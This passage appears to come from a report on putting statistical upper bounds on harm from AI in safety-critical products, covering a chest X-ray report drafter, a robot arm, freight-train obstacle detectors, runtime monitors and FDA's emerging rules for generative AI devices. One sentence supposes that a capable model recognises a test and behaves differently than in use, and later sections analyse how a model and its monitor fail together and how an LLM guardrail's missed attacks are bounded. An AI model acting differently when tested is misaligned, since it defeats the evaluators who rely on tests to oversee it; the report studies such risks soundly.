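Automatic scoring adds its own errors. Sun and colleagues used a standard program that lists the findings in a report. One configuration seemed to more than double the accuracy score, from 0.07 to 0.17. The researchers traced the gain to a stock phrase about normal heart size, which the program had counted as an enlarged heart. When enlarged heart was left out of the score, the configuration scored worse than the one it had seemed to beat.

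A manufacturer can improve the reference by using a better examination. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, studied emergency patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. CT can reveal a small pneumothorax that doesn't show on an X-ray, but doctors don't order it for everyone, so these patients may differ from the hospital's other patients.

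It also helps to define failure narrowly. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, two raters agreed only moderately overall on language models' answers, but both confirmed 41 of the 44 answers that the study classed as dangerous. A bound on plainly dangerous errors can therefore be lower than a bound on all errors, as long as the manufacturer doesn't also present it as a bound on all errors.

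### Groups with few cases

A group with few cases gets a much weaker bound than the whole test set. Suppose the drafter passes 3,000 independent tests, 50 of them on patients with a severely curved spine. The pooled bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, but the bound for patients with such a spine is 5.8%. The pooled result can't tighten the group's bound, because if the group makes up one in 60 patients, a 6% failure rate within it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

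Very large studies can also have too few cases in some patient groups. At one of the four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study, Wong and colleagues had 103,818 patient encounters, but only 30 involved an Asian patient with sepsis. Even a model that caught all 30 could have a miss rate of up to 9.5% for such patients, at 95% confidence.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* tested a language model that looks for errors in radiology reports. On 44,839 reports from a second center, its accuracy rounded to 100%. Its balanced accuracy, which weights rare and common categories equally, was 94%. Its combined score for missed errors and false alarms was 0.97 for chest reports that contained errors and 0.84 for spine reports.

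### Open-ended inputs

A language model may change its answer when a person rephrases the question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) paired 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 rewordings that kept the meaning. Depending on the model and the dataset, 3% to 37% of the answers flipped between yes and no. Changes like replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" were among the milder ones, flipping 6–8% of answers. Changes like rewording "Is there…?" as "Is there any sign of…?" flipped 25–35%.

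A model that ignores the image can be perfectly consistent and still miss every pneumothorax, so consistency alone does not show that a model is safe. In one comparison, the largest MedGemma model had the lowest flip rate, 9.4%, but it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image.

The answer format also matters. Yu and colleagues asked the same models either to describe all six findings together or to answer yes or no to each one. The third model in their study, LLaVA-Med, reported no findings when asked to describe them together and every finding when asked about each one. The drafter's manufacturer can fix the instruction and test that exact wording. The robot arm's manufacturer can't, because workers choose their own words, so the test set needs a sample of real requests. Requests collected elsewhere may be a poor substitute. In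 *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, two language models that sorted patients' inquiries lost about 20 percentage points on a standard accuracy score when the inquiries came from another website.

If a model fails on at most 1% of conversation turns, the chance of at least one failure in a ten-turn conversation can be as high as 10%. The 1% must be measured on real conversations, because an early mistake changes what the user asks next, and a fixed list of questions can't reproduce that. Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, note that most evaluations score single questions. They built a test of 189 cases with 473 linked questions, which is still an average of only 2.5 per case.

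A test may also contain material the model saw in training. Suppose the drafter's foundation model memorised the reports for 40% of the test X-rays and makes no errors on them. If its true omission rate is 4%, the test will show 2.4%. The drafter's manufacturer may not be able to check for this, because another company trained the foundation model. Sun and colleagues could not rule out overlap even in a model they had trained themselves, because one public collection had no reliable patient identifiers. The safest test images are unpublished ones taken after training ended, but even these overlap with the training data if the hospital supplied earlier X-rays of the same patients for training.

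A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in actual use. Kaur argues that if a single decision to do so governs all the model's answers, adding more test questions can't solve the problem, because every answer depends on that decision.

### Simulated trials

Simulation lets a manufacturer test rare and dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Before these trials can count toward a bound, the manufacturer must know how often the simulator passes a movement that would fail in reality. Call this probability $q$. If simulated scenes occur as often as they do in the workshop, then

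$$\text{real failure rate} \le \text{simulated failure rate} + q$$

Engineers can estimate $q$ by setting up the same scene in the workshop and in the simulator and comparing the results. If they test 2,995 random pairs and find no case in which only the real arm fails, $q$ is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the arm then passes 3 million simulated reaches, which bounds the simulated failure rate at one in a million, the combined bound is 0.1001%. If the arm had also passed all the real reaches, those tests alone would have given almost the same bound.

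A general claim that the simulator is realistic, or even 99% accurate, can't justify a bound of one in a million, because the arm may fail in exactly the situations where the simulator differs from reality. The National Academies describe a robot whose success at grasping objects dropped drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper, and a simulator could easily get either slightly wrong.

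Physical measurements can limit $q$ with less effort for simple questions. If engineers have measured the longest stopping distance for every permitted load and floor surface, the simulator can use that distance in every run. It will then overstate how far the arm travels after a stop signal, which errs on the side of safety. No comparable measurement exists for how the model interprets a gloved hand among the goods, though simulation is still useful there for finding failures to fix.

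### Remedies and their gaps

The manufacturer can define the operating domain before testing, for example as frontal X-rays of adults taken on approved machines. This prevents it from excluding awkward cases after seeing the results. The mix of patients can still change within those limits, and a hospital may use the drafter outside them.

Stratified sampling draws enough cases from each important group instead of taking patients as they come. If a group makes up one in 60 patients, random sampling would need about 32,000 cases to find 528 from that group, whereas a targeted search needs only the 528. Separate bounds for each group can also be combined to match each hospital's mix of cases. Suppose tests of 1,000 bedside and 1,000 other X-rays give upper bounds of 15% and 4%. The combined bound is then about 9.5% for a hospital with equal numbers of both, and at most 15% for any mix. This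 works only for groups that someone thought to separate, and only if cases within each group resemble those at the new hospital.

A bound can also include an allowance for a limited shift. If no type of case becomes more than $\Lambda$ times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. For $\Lambda = 2$, the drafter's 5.2% becomes 10.4%. Another allowance assumes that at most a share $\delta$ of cases has changed, in any way, and adds $\delta$ to the bound. With $\delta$ at 1%, a bound of one in a million becomes just over 1%, so this version is useless for very rare failures. Neither allowance provides a way to find $\Lambda$ or $\delta$ for next year's patients, and no finite $\Lambda$ covers a type of case that was absent from the tests.

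A hospital can instead test the product on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Yu and colleagues tried this with 25 to 200 labelled answers from the receiving site. Methods that relied mainly on local counts usually estimated the models' reliability better than methods that carried over patterns from other hospitals, though most of the advantage came from one site. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the later result only 87% of the time, and 78% at the hardest site. Using the exact binomial bound avoids part of this problem, but even if the product omits none of 200 local pneumothoraces, the upper bound on its omission rate is still 1.5%.

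Finally, a separate detector can reject unfamiliar inputs. If 2% of X-rays fall outside the operating domain and the detector misses a tenth of them, undetected cases add at most 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. But the National Academies warn that such detectors often use machine learning and make errors too. A neural network tends to represent only the features useful for its training task, so it may process a new kind of object as if it were a familiar one. Testers also have to measure the detector's miss rate on unfamiliar inputs, and they can't draw a random sample of objects that no one has thought to include.

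## Bounding the whole system rather than the model

A product usually has a safeguard that can catch the model's mistakes, such as a laser scanner, a second program or a radiologist. These safeguards fail too, so a bound on harm has to combine the failure rates of all the parts. The parts often fail together, and a manufacturer that treats their failures as independent can claim a bound a hundred times too low.

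### Adding and multiplying bounds

When any one of several events would cause harm, the union bound limits the probability that at least one of them happens:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } A_n) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_n)$$

If engineers have shown that in any year the robot arm has at most a 0.1% chance of crushing a hand, a 0.05% chance of driving into someone and a 0.05% chance of dropping a load on someone, then the chance of at least one such accident is at most 0.2%. This bound holds whether or not the accidents are related. If the two rarer accidents happened only when a hand was also crushed, the true chance would be at most 0.1%, half the bound. With $n$ hazards, the sum of their exact probabilities is at most $n$ times the chance of at least one accident.

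When several things must all go wrong before anyone gets hurt, the probabilities multiply, but only in this form:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \times P(C \text{ given } A \text{ and } B)$$

The usual mistake, as with the radiologists' miss rate, is to use the probability of $B$ instead of the probability of $B$ given $A$. For the arm, the formula requires the scanner's failure rate when the model is already moving the arm onto a hand, not its rate on a test bench. If low sun through a window blinds both the cameras and the scanner, the first rate is much higher than the second. Ignoring this dependence when multiplying the probabilities can therefore underestimate the risk by orders of magnitude.

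### When the model and its monitor fail together

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a model in operation and can stop or override it. Suppose the model fails once in 100 demands and the monitor, in its own tests, misses one failure in 100. The upper bound that the manufacturer can justify for how often the model fails and the monitor misses it depends on what the manufacturer knows about the connection between the two.

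| What the manufacturer knows | Undetected failures per demand |
|---|---|
| The two fail independently | $10^{-4}$, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% of model failures also defeat the monitor | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, or about 1 in 900 |
| Nothing about the connection | $10^{-2}$, or 1 in 100 |

The middle row comes from splitting the model's failures into two groups. A share $\beta$ has a cause that also defeats the monitor, and the monitor misses the rest at its ordinary rate $m$. If the model fails with probability $p$, the rate of undetected failures is

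$$p\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m] = 0.01 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.00109$$

The shared causes account for more than 90% of this rate. A monitor ten times better at everything else would lower it by only about 7%, so money is far better spent on reducing $\beta$.

In the last row, the manufacturer may have tested the monitor only on faults that its engineers made up. The monitor could catch 99% of those and still miss every failure that the model produces. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so the manufacturer can claim only a bound of 1 in 100, with no credit for the monitor, even if the monitor works very well.

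Testing the monitor on the model's own failures removes the need for an assumption. To support a 1% bound on the monitor's miss rate at 95% confidence, it must again catch all of 299 failures, and the model needs about 30,000 demands to produce that many. Testing the model and monitor together until they support a bound of $10^{-4}$ takes 29,956 demands, so splitting the system into parts saves no testing here. Engineers can, however, rerun the collected failures whenever they change the monitor, as long as the model stays the same.

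A weaker claim takes much less testing. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29 model failures, that shows it misses at most 10% of failures. A model that fails on 1% of demands will produce 29 failures in about 2,900 demands. If that 1% rate is known, the result supports a bound of $10^{-3}$ on the failure rate of the model and monitor together.

### Sharing the confidence

The union bound also applies to the chance that a statistical bound is wrong, so a manufacturer that wants 95% confidence in the bound for the whole system can divide a 5% chance of error between the bounds for the model and the monitor.

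With an equal split, each part gets 2.5%, and a 1% bound on each takes 368 failure-free tests. If a test of the monitor costs far more than a test of the model, the manufacturer can instead allot 1% to the model and 4% to the monitor. The model then needs 459 tests and the monitor 321, which is more tests in total but fewer of the expensive ones. The allowance covers only sampling error, so no confidence level protects the result if an assumed value for $\beta$ is wrong.

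Choosing the best of several monitors also reduces confidence in its bound. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in a language model that reads requests to another AI system and blocks the malicious ones. A written instruction controls what the model blocks, so the developer prepares $N$ candidate instructions and tests them all on the same held-out attacks. The developer then calculates an exact binomial upper bound on each instruction's rate of missed attacks, giving each bound only $1/N$ of the total allowed probability of being wrong. The developer picks the instruction that blocks the fewest harmless requests among those whose bound is below the limit.

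Without the division, a candidate would often pass by luck. If 20 candidates all have true miss rates just above 1%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing 299 tests. With a separate test set for each, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. Dividing the allowance by 20 to account for all the candidates roughly doubles the requirement, to 597 tests.

Jawad and colleagues also have a version that rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results. Ordinary bounds would fail because the search would gradually fit the instructions to the test set. Their procedure therefore limits the information the search receives about the protected attacks, mostly to whether a bound from the training data held up, and ends the search when this information budget runs out. Both versions bound the share of all attacks that the monitor misses, but the chain needs the monitor's miss rate among attacks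 that would also defeat the system behind it.

### A simple fallback for an unverified controller

Runtime assurance is a design meant to bound a system's risk regardless of how often the model fails. An unverified controller, such as a learned model, runs the machine in normal operation. A second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, does little more than bring the machine to a safe state. A switch hands control to the second controller before the machine reaches a point where it can no longer be made safe. The bound then depends on the switch, its sensors and the second controller, even if the learned model makes the worst possible choice every time.

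*How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*, an article from LDRA, which sells software testing tools, describes a similar design in which a conventional "guardian" program checks the output of a black-box model. The article relates this design to IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, which lets a manufacturer give parts of a program different safety classes if it explains what prevents one part from harming another. The parts need not run on separate hardware, but a guardian that shares a processor with the model must still get computing time when the model hangs.

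The design fails if the switch can't detect the danger. In an example from the National Academies, a driver-assistance system is meant only for freeways in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but checking for fog takes computer vision, which has the same weakness as the driving system.

The system must also have a safe state that the fallback can reach. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, unless it has already pinned someone against a wall, but a drone can't simply stop in the air.

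Finally, there has to be enough time. For a moving machine, the switch must act while the distance to the obstacle is at least

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes, and $a$ the deceleration. A freight train at 120 km/h that needs two seconds to react and slows by 0.5 metres per second every second travels about 1.2 km before it stops. At 60 km/h it needs about 310 metres. If its cameras recognise a car on the track only from 500 metres, perfectly verified brakes will not prevent a collision at the higher speed. Slowing down when the picture is unclear helps twice, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the cameras more time. The National Academies recommend this kind of hedging for a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

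Computer scientists have proved similar guarantees for cost. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last and can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10. A skier who trusts a forecast of a short season and keeps renting would pay 100 if the season lasted 100 days. A skier who rents for nine days and then buys never pays more than 19, and always pays less than twice the lowest possible cost, however bad the forecast. As with a verified fallback, the guarantee comes from the fixed rule, not the prediction. Zhao and colleagues caution that architecture alone does not extend the guarantees of the parts to the whole system, because the parts may share computers, data and causes of failure.

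### When there is no safe default

The report drafter has no safe fallback equivalent to a robot standing still. A simple guardian could check whether a draft contradicts itself about the left lung from one sentence to the next, but it can't check whether "the lungs are clear" is true, because that requires reading the X-ray. Only another learned model or a person can do that, which brings back the problem of shared failures.

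Withholding a draft can also cause harm. In an invented example, the hospital takes 50,000 X-rays a year and the drafter omits 20 of its 500 pneumothoraces. A monitor flags 90% of those omissions, which is 18, along with 5% of all other drafts, which is about 2,500. Without the monitor, radiologists would have missed 10% of the 18, and 5% of these misses would have led to serious injury, so the monitor prevents about 0.09 serious injuries a year. But if the hospital holds flagged X-rays for a second opinion, and the delay seriously harms one patient in 20,000, the monitor causes about 0.125 serious injuries a year, which is more than it prevents. For the arm, 2,500 needless stops a year would waste some time and annoy the workers.

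A bound for a clinical monitor therefore needs two terms, one for the errors it misses and one for the harm done by what happens after an alarm. The second term is very large for some recommendations. If software advises on whether to operate on a patient tonight, withholding its advice doesn't postpone the decision, and both operating and waiting can kill the patient.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

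Researchers at the University of Bremen have applied redundancy to a learned component and calculated a rate for the whole system. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) considers freight trains that run without staff on ordinary European tracks. The signalling system already keeps other trains away, so the danger is a fallen tree or a car on a level crossing that the train's cameras do not detect.

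Conventional software controls the brakes, and learned models only interpret sensor data. The train thus has a verified fallback, but it works only if the learned models detect the obstacle. The target is fewer than $10^{-7}$ undetected obstacles an hour, the limit for SIL 3. The report justifies this target on the grounds that a freight train endangers few people, and it excludes dangerous cargo. It also limits the speed to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for detection at higher speeds.

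Each detection module contains two detectors, one using ordinary image processing and one using a neural network. If either reports an obstacle, so does the module. The train has three modules and brakes unless all three report that the track is clear. A collision therefore requires all six detectors to miss the same obstacle.

The calculation assumes that each detector misses 4% of obstacles, and that an obstacle or a degraded image appears twice a day, or 1/12 times an hour. If the detectors fail independently, a module misses $0.04^2$, or 0.16%. One module alone then gives $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ undetected obstacles an hour, more than a thousand times the target. (An earlier paper, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, gave $6 \times 10^{-5}$, which does not follow from its own inputs.) Two modules come to $2.1 \times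 10^{-7}$, about twice the target. Three give

$$\frac{1}{12} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

an hour, nearly 300 times better than required.

The 4% miss rate is an assumption, and the report cites published results in which neither kind of detector gets below 2%. The claim depends almost entirely on the detectors failing independently, and hardly at all on the exact rate. Even if each detector missed 10% of obstacles, the same multiplication would give $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$, which still meets the target.

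#### How the tests would work

To estimate a network's miss rate, Peleska and colleagues first analyse its layers mathematically and sort images into classes that the network treats alike. Testers then draw random obstacle images until every known class has turned up at least once, and repeat this many times. The method resembles the coupon collector's problem of working out how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards. Enough draws would probably reveal any further class of obstacles that the network always misses. In case one remains undetected, the testers take the largest share of obstacle images it could plausibly make up and add that to the measured miss rate.

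The classes help show that the tests have exercised the whole network, but the tests still need as many samples as ordinary testing. Ruling out a hidden class with a 1% share of the images takes about 300 random images. That number is practical because each detector has to be accurate only to within a few per cent. The Bremen team tried the class analysis on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because there was no public collection of railway obstacle images.

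To test whether the two detectors are independent, a program finds the pixels that determined each one's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Detectors that recognise a car by different features, such as its wheels and its radiator grille, should fail for different reasons.

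#### Why the independence claim is weak

Failing to find a relationship doesn't prove that there is none, especially with a small sample. It is also hard to see how two good detectors could pass the test, since both should respond to pixels on the obstacle. When the obstacle is on the left of the picture, both sets of pixels should be on the left.

A more serious problem is that detectors using different features can still have high miss rates on the same obstacles, as Littlewood and Strigini explained for programs written by separate teams. If one obstacle in ten is hard to see, such as a dark object at dusk, and each detector misses 40% of the hard ones and none of the others, its average miss rate is still 4%. If the six detectors fail independently on any given hard obstacle, they all miss $0.1 \times 0.4^6$, or about 0.04%, of obstacles. The rate is $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$ an hour, which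 is 340 times the target and 100,000 times the figure from plain multiplication.

To meet the target, all six may miss the same obstacle at most about once in 830,000 obstacles. Showing this directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. One train meeting two obstacles a day would need about 3,400 years to encounter that many.

Fog, snow and sandstorms would affect every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that at least one channel detects the problem and that the train then stops. They reason that fog produces a series of identical, shapeless images and that snow looks like random noise. The assumption is plausible for dense fog, but light fog that hides only distant objects would be harder to detect. The modules also share the voter that compares them. The calculation assumes a voter developed to SIL 4, the strictest level, and adding modules does not reduce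 the voter's failures.

The European railway standard EN 50129 allows credit for redundancy only against random hardware faults, which excludes errors that a network has learned. For those errors, Peleska and colleagues therefore rely on UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which permits an argument about them but sets no numerical target. They conclude that such trains are certifiable today, but their numbers support only a weaker conclusion about how much independence between the detectors would help if they had it. They also suggest combining cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This is more promising, since a dark object at dusk is a problem mainly for cameras.

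### People as a safeguard

A radiologist who checks drafts is also a monitor, so the calculation should include the radiologist's miss rate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with less checking than usual, makes that rate hard to predict. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of this tendency. That awareness is useful, but it does not provide the numerical miss rate needed to calculate a bound.

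In the running example, radiologists working alone miss 1% of pneumothoraces. If they missed the same share of the drafter's 20 omissions a year, 0.2 a year would get through. The earlier estimate of two a year assumed that they miss 10%. In terms of the model and monitor above, a 10% miss rate corresponds to about 9% of omissions defeating the radiologist as well.

The higher rate could come from faint images, the draft's influence on the radiologist, or both. The model's output has no such influence on a laser scanner's measurements.

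An experiment could separate the two. Radiologists would read 200 X-rays on which the drafter had actually omitted a pneumothorax, once with the draft and once without it, several weeks apart and in random order. If they missed 8 without the draft and 20 with it, the rise from the usual 1% to 4% would come from harder images, and the rise from 4% to 10% from the draft. The exact upper bound on the 10% would be about 14%, or higher if only a few radiologists did all the reading, since one person's readings are not independent.

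Collecting 200 real omissions would take this hospital ten years. A researcher could save time by deleting the finding from correct drafts, but most of those X-rays would be easy ones. The experiment would then measure the effect of the draft but not that of the harder images, so the result would be too low to use in a bound.

Radiologists in an experiment may also check more carefully than they do at work. In this study every draft omits something, whereas in the hospital only one draft in 2,500 omits a pneumothorax. A more realistic test would mix a few drafts with known omissions into the ordinary workload and withdraw them before anyone acts on the signed reports.

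The miss rate can also change when the software improves. If a new version halves the drafter's omission rate to 2%, but radiologists trust it more and overlook 20% of its omissions instead of 10%, two omissions a year still reach patients. The manufacturer therefore can't combine the new model's test results with a study of radiologists who used the old one. A hospital could protect itself by having radiologists record their own findings before they open the draft. This keeps the draft from influencing the first reading but gives up much of the time the software was meant to save.

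A person supervising a machine also has limited time to react. A worker with a stop button can't prevent an injury that happens half a second after the arm starts to move. The Bremen design avoids relying on quick reactions. When the train can no longer run by itself, it makes an emergency stop before a remote operator or driver takes over.

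## Medical devices built on generative models

The manufacturer needs permission to sell the report drafter before a hospital can buy it. The United States and the European Union both require evidence that the device does its job and an argument that its benefits outweigh its risks, but neither requires an upper bound on the number of patients it will injure. How much evidence a generative model needs is still unsettled.

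### Routes to the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places devices in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high). Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials. Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route, where the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already lawfully on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can take the De Novo route. FDA cleared more than 96% of AI-enabled devices through 510(k), according to an American Hospital Association figure reported by 24x7.

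Like the French railway criterion, 510(k) compares a new product with an old one, so it does not require an estimate of how much harm the new one causes. Small losses can also accumulate across successive products. If each new drafter's rate of omitting pneumothoraces could be one percentage point higher than its predicate's, the fifth successor's rate could be five points higher than the original's.

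At least one device with a large language model uses this approach. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, cites an UpDoc product that FDA cleared in December 2025. The model holds the conversation, while a fixed protocol runs behind it and a clinician supervises. As with the arm's scanner, ordinary rules limit what the model can do. The drafter's manufacturer can't copy this design because its product is the text the model writes.

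Two products much more like the drafter have Breakthrough Device designation. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names them as Cognita Chest X-Ray, designated in March 2026, and Aidoc's First Read, designated in June. Both analyse chest X-rays and draft preliminary findings for a physician to review. The designation speeds up development and review of devices that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. It is not clearance, and it doesn't mean FDA has accepted the product's error rate.

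FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance with confidence intervals, including for patient subgroups, and plan how they will monitor the device. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the "B-list", its second tier of priorities for the year that ended on 30 September 2026. That listing doesn't show that FDA has finished the guidance.

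### FDA's two risk axes

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether acting on the paper's ideas would require new legal powers.

The paper ranks the risk of a software function on two axes, the first being how independently the function acts. At the low end, it gives non-directive information, such as a heart disease risk score. It may also direct someone to act, for example by sending a patient to the emergency department, or take action itself, under a clinician's supervision or alone. The second axis is how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Among the paper's examples given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone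 for poison ivy ranks low and advising a patient on insulin doses ranks high, although both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The axes only partly mirror ISO 14971. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) finds that they do mirror it, because less oversight makes harm more probable and worse consequences make it more severe. In the risk formula from the first section, the activity axis mostly describes $u$, the chance that a failure goes uncorrected, and the consequence axis describes $h$ and $s$, the chance of harm and its severity. Neither axis includes $p$, how often the model fails, so a drafter that omits 1% of pneumothoraces and one that omits 20% would occupy the same place on the grid. The grid can help decide how much evidence to demand, as FDA proposes,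 but it can't show how much risk remains.

Even placing the drafter on FDA's grid is difficult. A radiologist can check each draft against the image, which suggests a low position on the activity axis. But a patient may be sent home because the draft says "the lungs are clear." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that manufacturers and reviewers place similar devices in the same way. It also worries that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around a category instead of around the risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III or what evidence each part of it would require.

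FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients are less able to judge an output. The Chamber objects to any such presumption and would look at who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. The risk formula supports the Chamber's focus on review. But where nobody reviews the output, as when a patient consults a chatbot at home, $u$ may be close to 1, and the presumption is a sensible default.

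### Benchmarks, then tests in the clinic

Before release, FDA would assess a device's "competency" in a process loosely modelled on how hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors. Manufacturers would begin with benchmarks, which are reusable tests run outside the clinic. According to the law firm WSGR, these would cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability, with extra tests for devices that carry out several steps by themselves.

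Innolitics lists ten elements, including calibration, which is useful for the drafter because it treats false confidence as a safety failure. A robustness test would run the same input repeatedly, and another test would compare patient subgroups. FDA would also count errors in both directions, so software that sends everyone to the emergency department would fail. The agency would test the finished device as hospitals will use it, because the instructions, filters and screen design around a foundation model all affect the result.

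FDA would have manufacturers set their scoring rules, expert judges and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This meets half of Levy and Perl's demand, because manufacturers could not move the threshold after seeing the results, but they would still propose it themselves. Lenz criticises the paper for not discussing how to derive acceptance criteria for a device with such varied outputs, and argues that this should come before choosing a test. Her criticism seems the most important one for residual risk, because a manufacturer could set a limit of 10% omissions in advance, meet it, and still have a dangerous drafter.

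The experts who judge the outputs should be independent of both the manufacturer and the company that built the model, and FDA would expect the same of a language model acting as judge. Innolitics welcomes automated judges as a way to save human labour. It suggests that radiologists annotate 1,000 reports to train a judge, which then handles the rest, and it has proposed auditing such judges against acceptance rates above 95%. If the judge may be wrong in up to 5% of cases, its errors alone can add five percentage points to a bound on the drafter's failures, which is more than the drafter's entire omission rate.

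FDA calls the next stage clinical confirmation and would not require a prospective study for every device. It describes five methods that can measure different steps between a model failure and harm.

| Method | What happens | What it can measure for the drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored patient data | Omission rate |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, but its output doesn't affect care | Omission rate among current patients |
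| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Very little, since the drafter never talks to patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge outputs for real cases | Omission rate, with a more careful reference |
| Prospective study | Clinicians use the device and researchers follow the results | Omissions, radiologists' misses and, in a large study, harm |

The Chamber wants FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. It can't be enough by itself for the drafter, because radiologists don't work from the draft during shadow deployment, so there is no way to measure how often they overlook the draft's omissions.

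The result also depends on what the device is compared with. FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", and notes that it may be right to test the clinician and the software together. In the running example, the drafter by itself fails the comparison because it omits 4% of pneumothoraces, while radiologists alone miss 1%. Radiologists who use the drafter pass because they miss an estimated 0.4%.

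Proving that takes a large study. With one group of patients for each way of working, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 2,400 pneumothoraces in each group, or nearly ten years of this hospital's cases. Showing only that the team's miss rate is no more than one percentage point higher would take about 340 in each group, or 16 months of cases. But that margin would allow radiologists with the drafter to miss 2% of pneumothoraces, twice as many as without it. FDA has asked how manufacturers should choose sample sizes, and the answer will depend most on the margin.

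### Too many inputs to test?

Developers have traditionally tested software with fixed inputs and outputs on a large representative sample. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's concern that for generative devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this to be practical. FDA compares the problem to assessing doctors, whom nobody tests on every case they might see (Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*).

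The concern is justified if "representative" means covering every kind of input, but it does not rule out a statistical bound. A test of 299 random cases with no failures supports a 1% bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence, however many possible inputs there are. The tester has to be able to sample cases as they occur in use and recognise failures. The drafter's manufacturer can sample such cases quite well, because the instruction is fixed and hospitals store their X-rays. Failures are harder to recognise in free text, but radiologists can agree on whether a report mentions a pneumothorax.

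The difficulty is much greater for a chatbot that advises patients. Before release there is no archive of its conversations, and a patient's next question depends on the chatbot's last answer. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warned that a device able to handle many new tasks may have an intended use with no clear limits. Without those limits, developers have no defined operating domain to sample from and so cannot put an upper bound on residual risk.

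The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. A licensing exam is informative because long experience shows how people who pass it go on to practise. There is no such experience with generative models, which can fail in ways that doctors rarely do. Sadanandan and Behzadan found models that changed their answer about the same X-ray when someone reworded the question. Similarly, the Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a general ability. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs, with a statement of where the device is unreliable. For the drafter, that would be a table with a bound for each finding, which is more useful than a pass in chest radiology.

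### Foundation models from another company

The drafter's manufacturer may know little about the foundation model it has adapted. FDA is considering voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master Files", through which the model's developer would give confidential information directly to FDA, and device manufacturers could refer to it with the developer's permission. According to Innolitics, FDA would like the files to include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups and a commitment to give notice of updates.

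Such a file could help with a problem that the manufacturer can't solve alone. If the foundation model's training data included the test X-rays, the measured omission rate is too low, and a record of that data might let FDA's reviewers detect the overlap. The file would not supply a failure rate for the drafter. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any use, and that device manufacturers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves.

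The weak point is that developers need not take part. FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics hopes that openness will help developers win business from device makers. This might work for a small developer that specialises in medicine, but a large one that makes only a tiny part of its sales from medical devices has much less to gain.

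### Less evidence before release, more after

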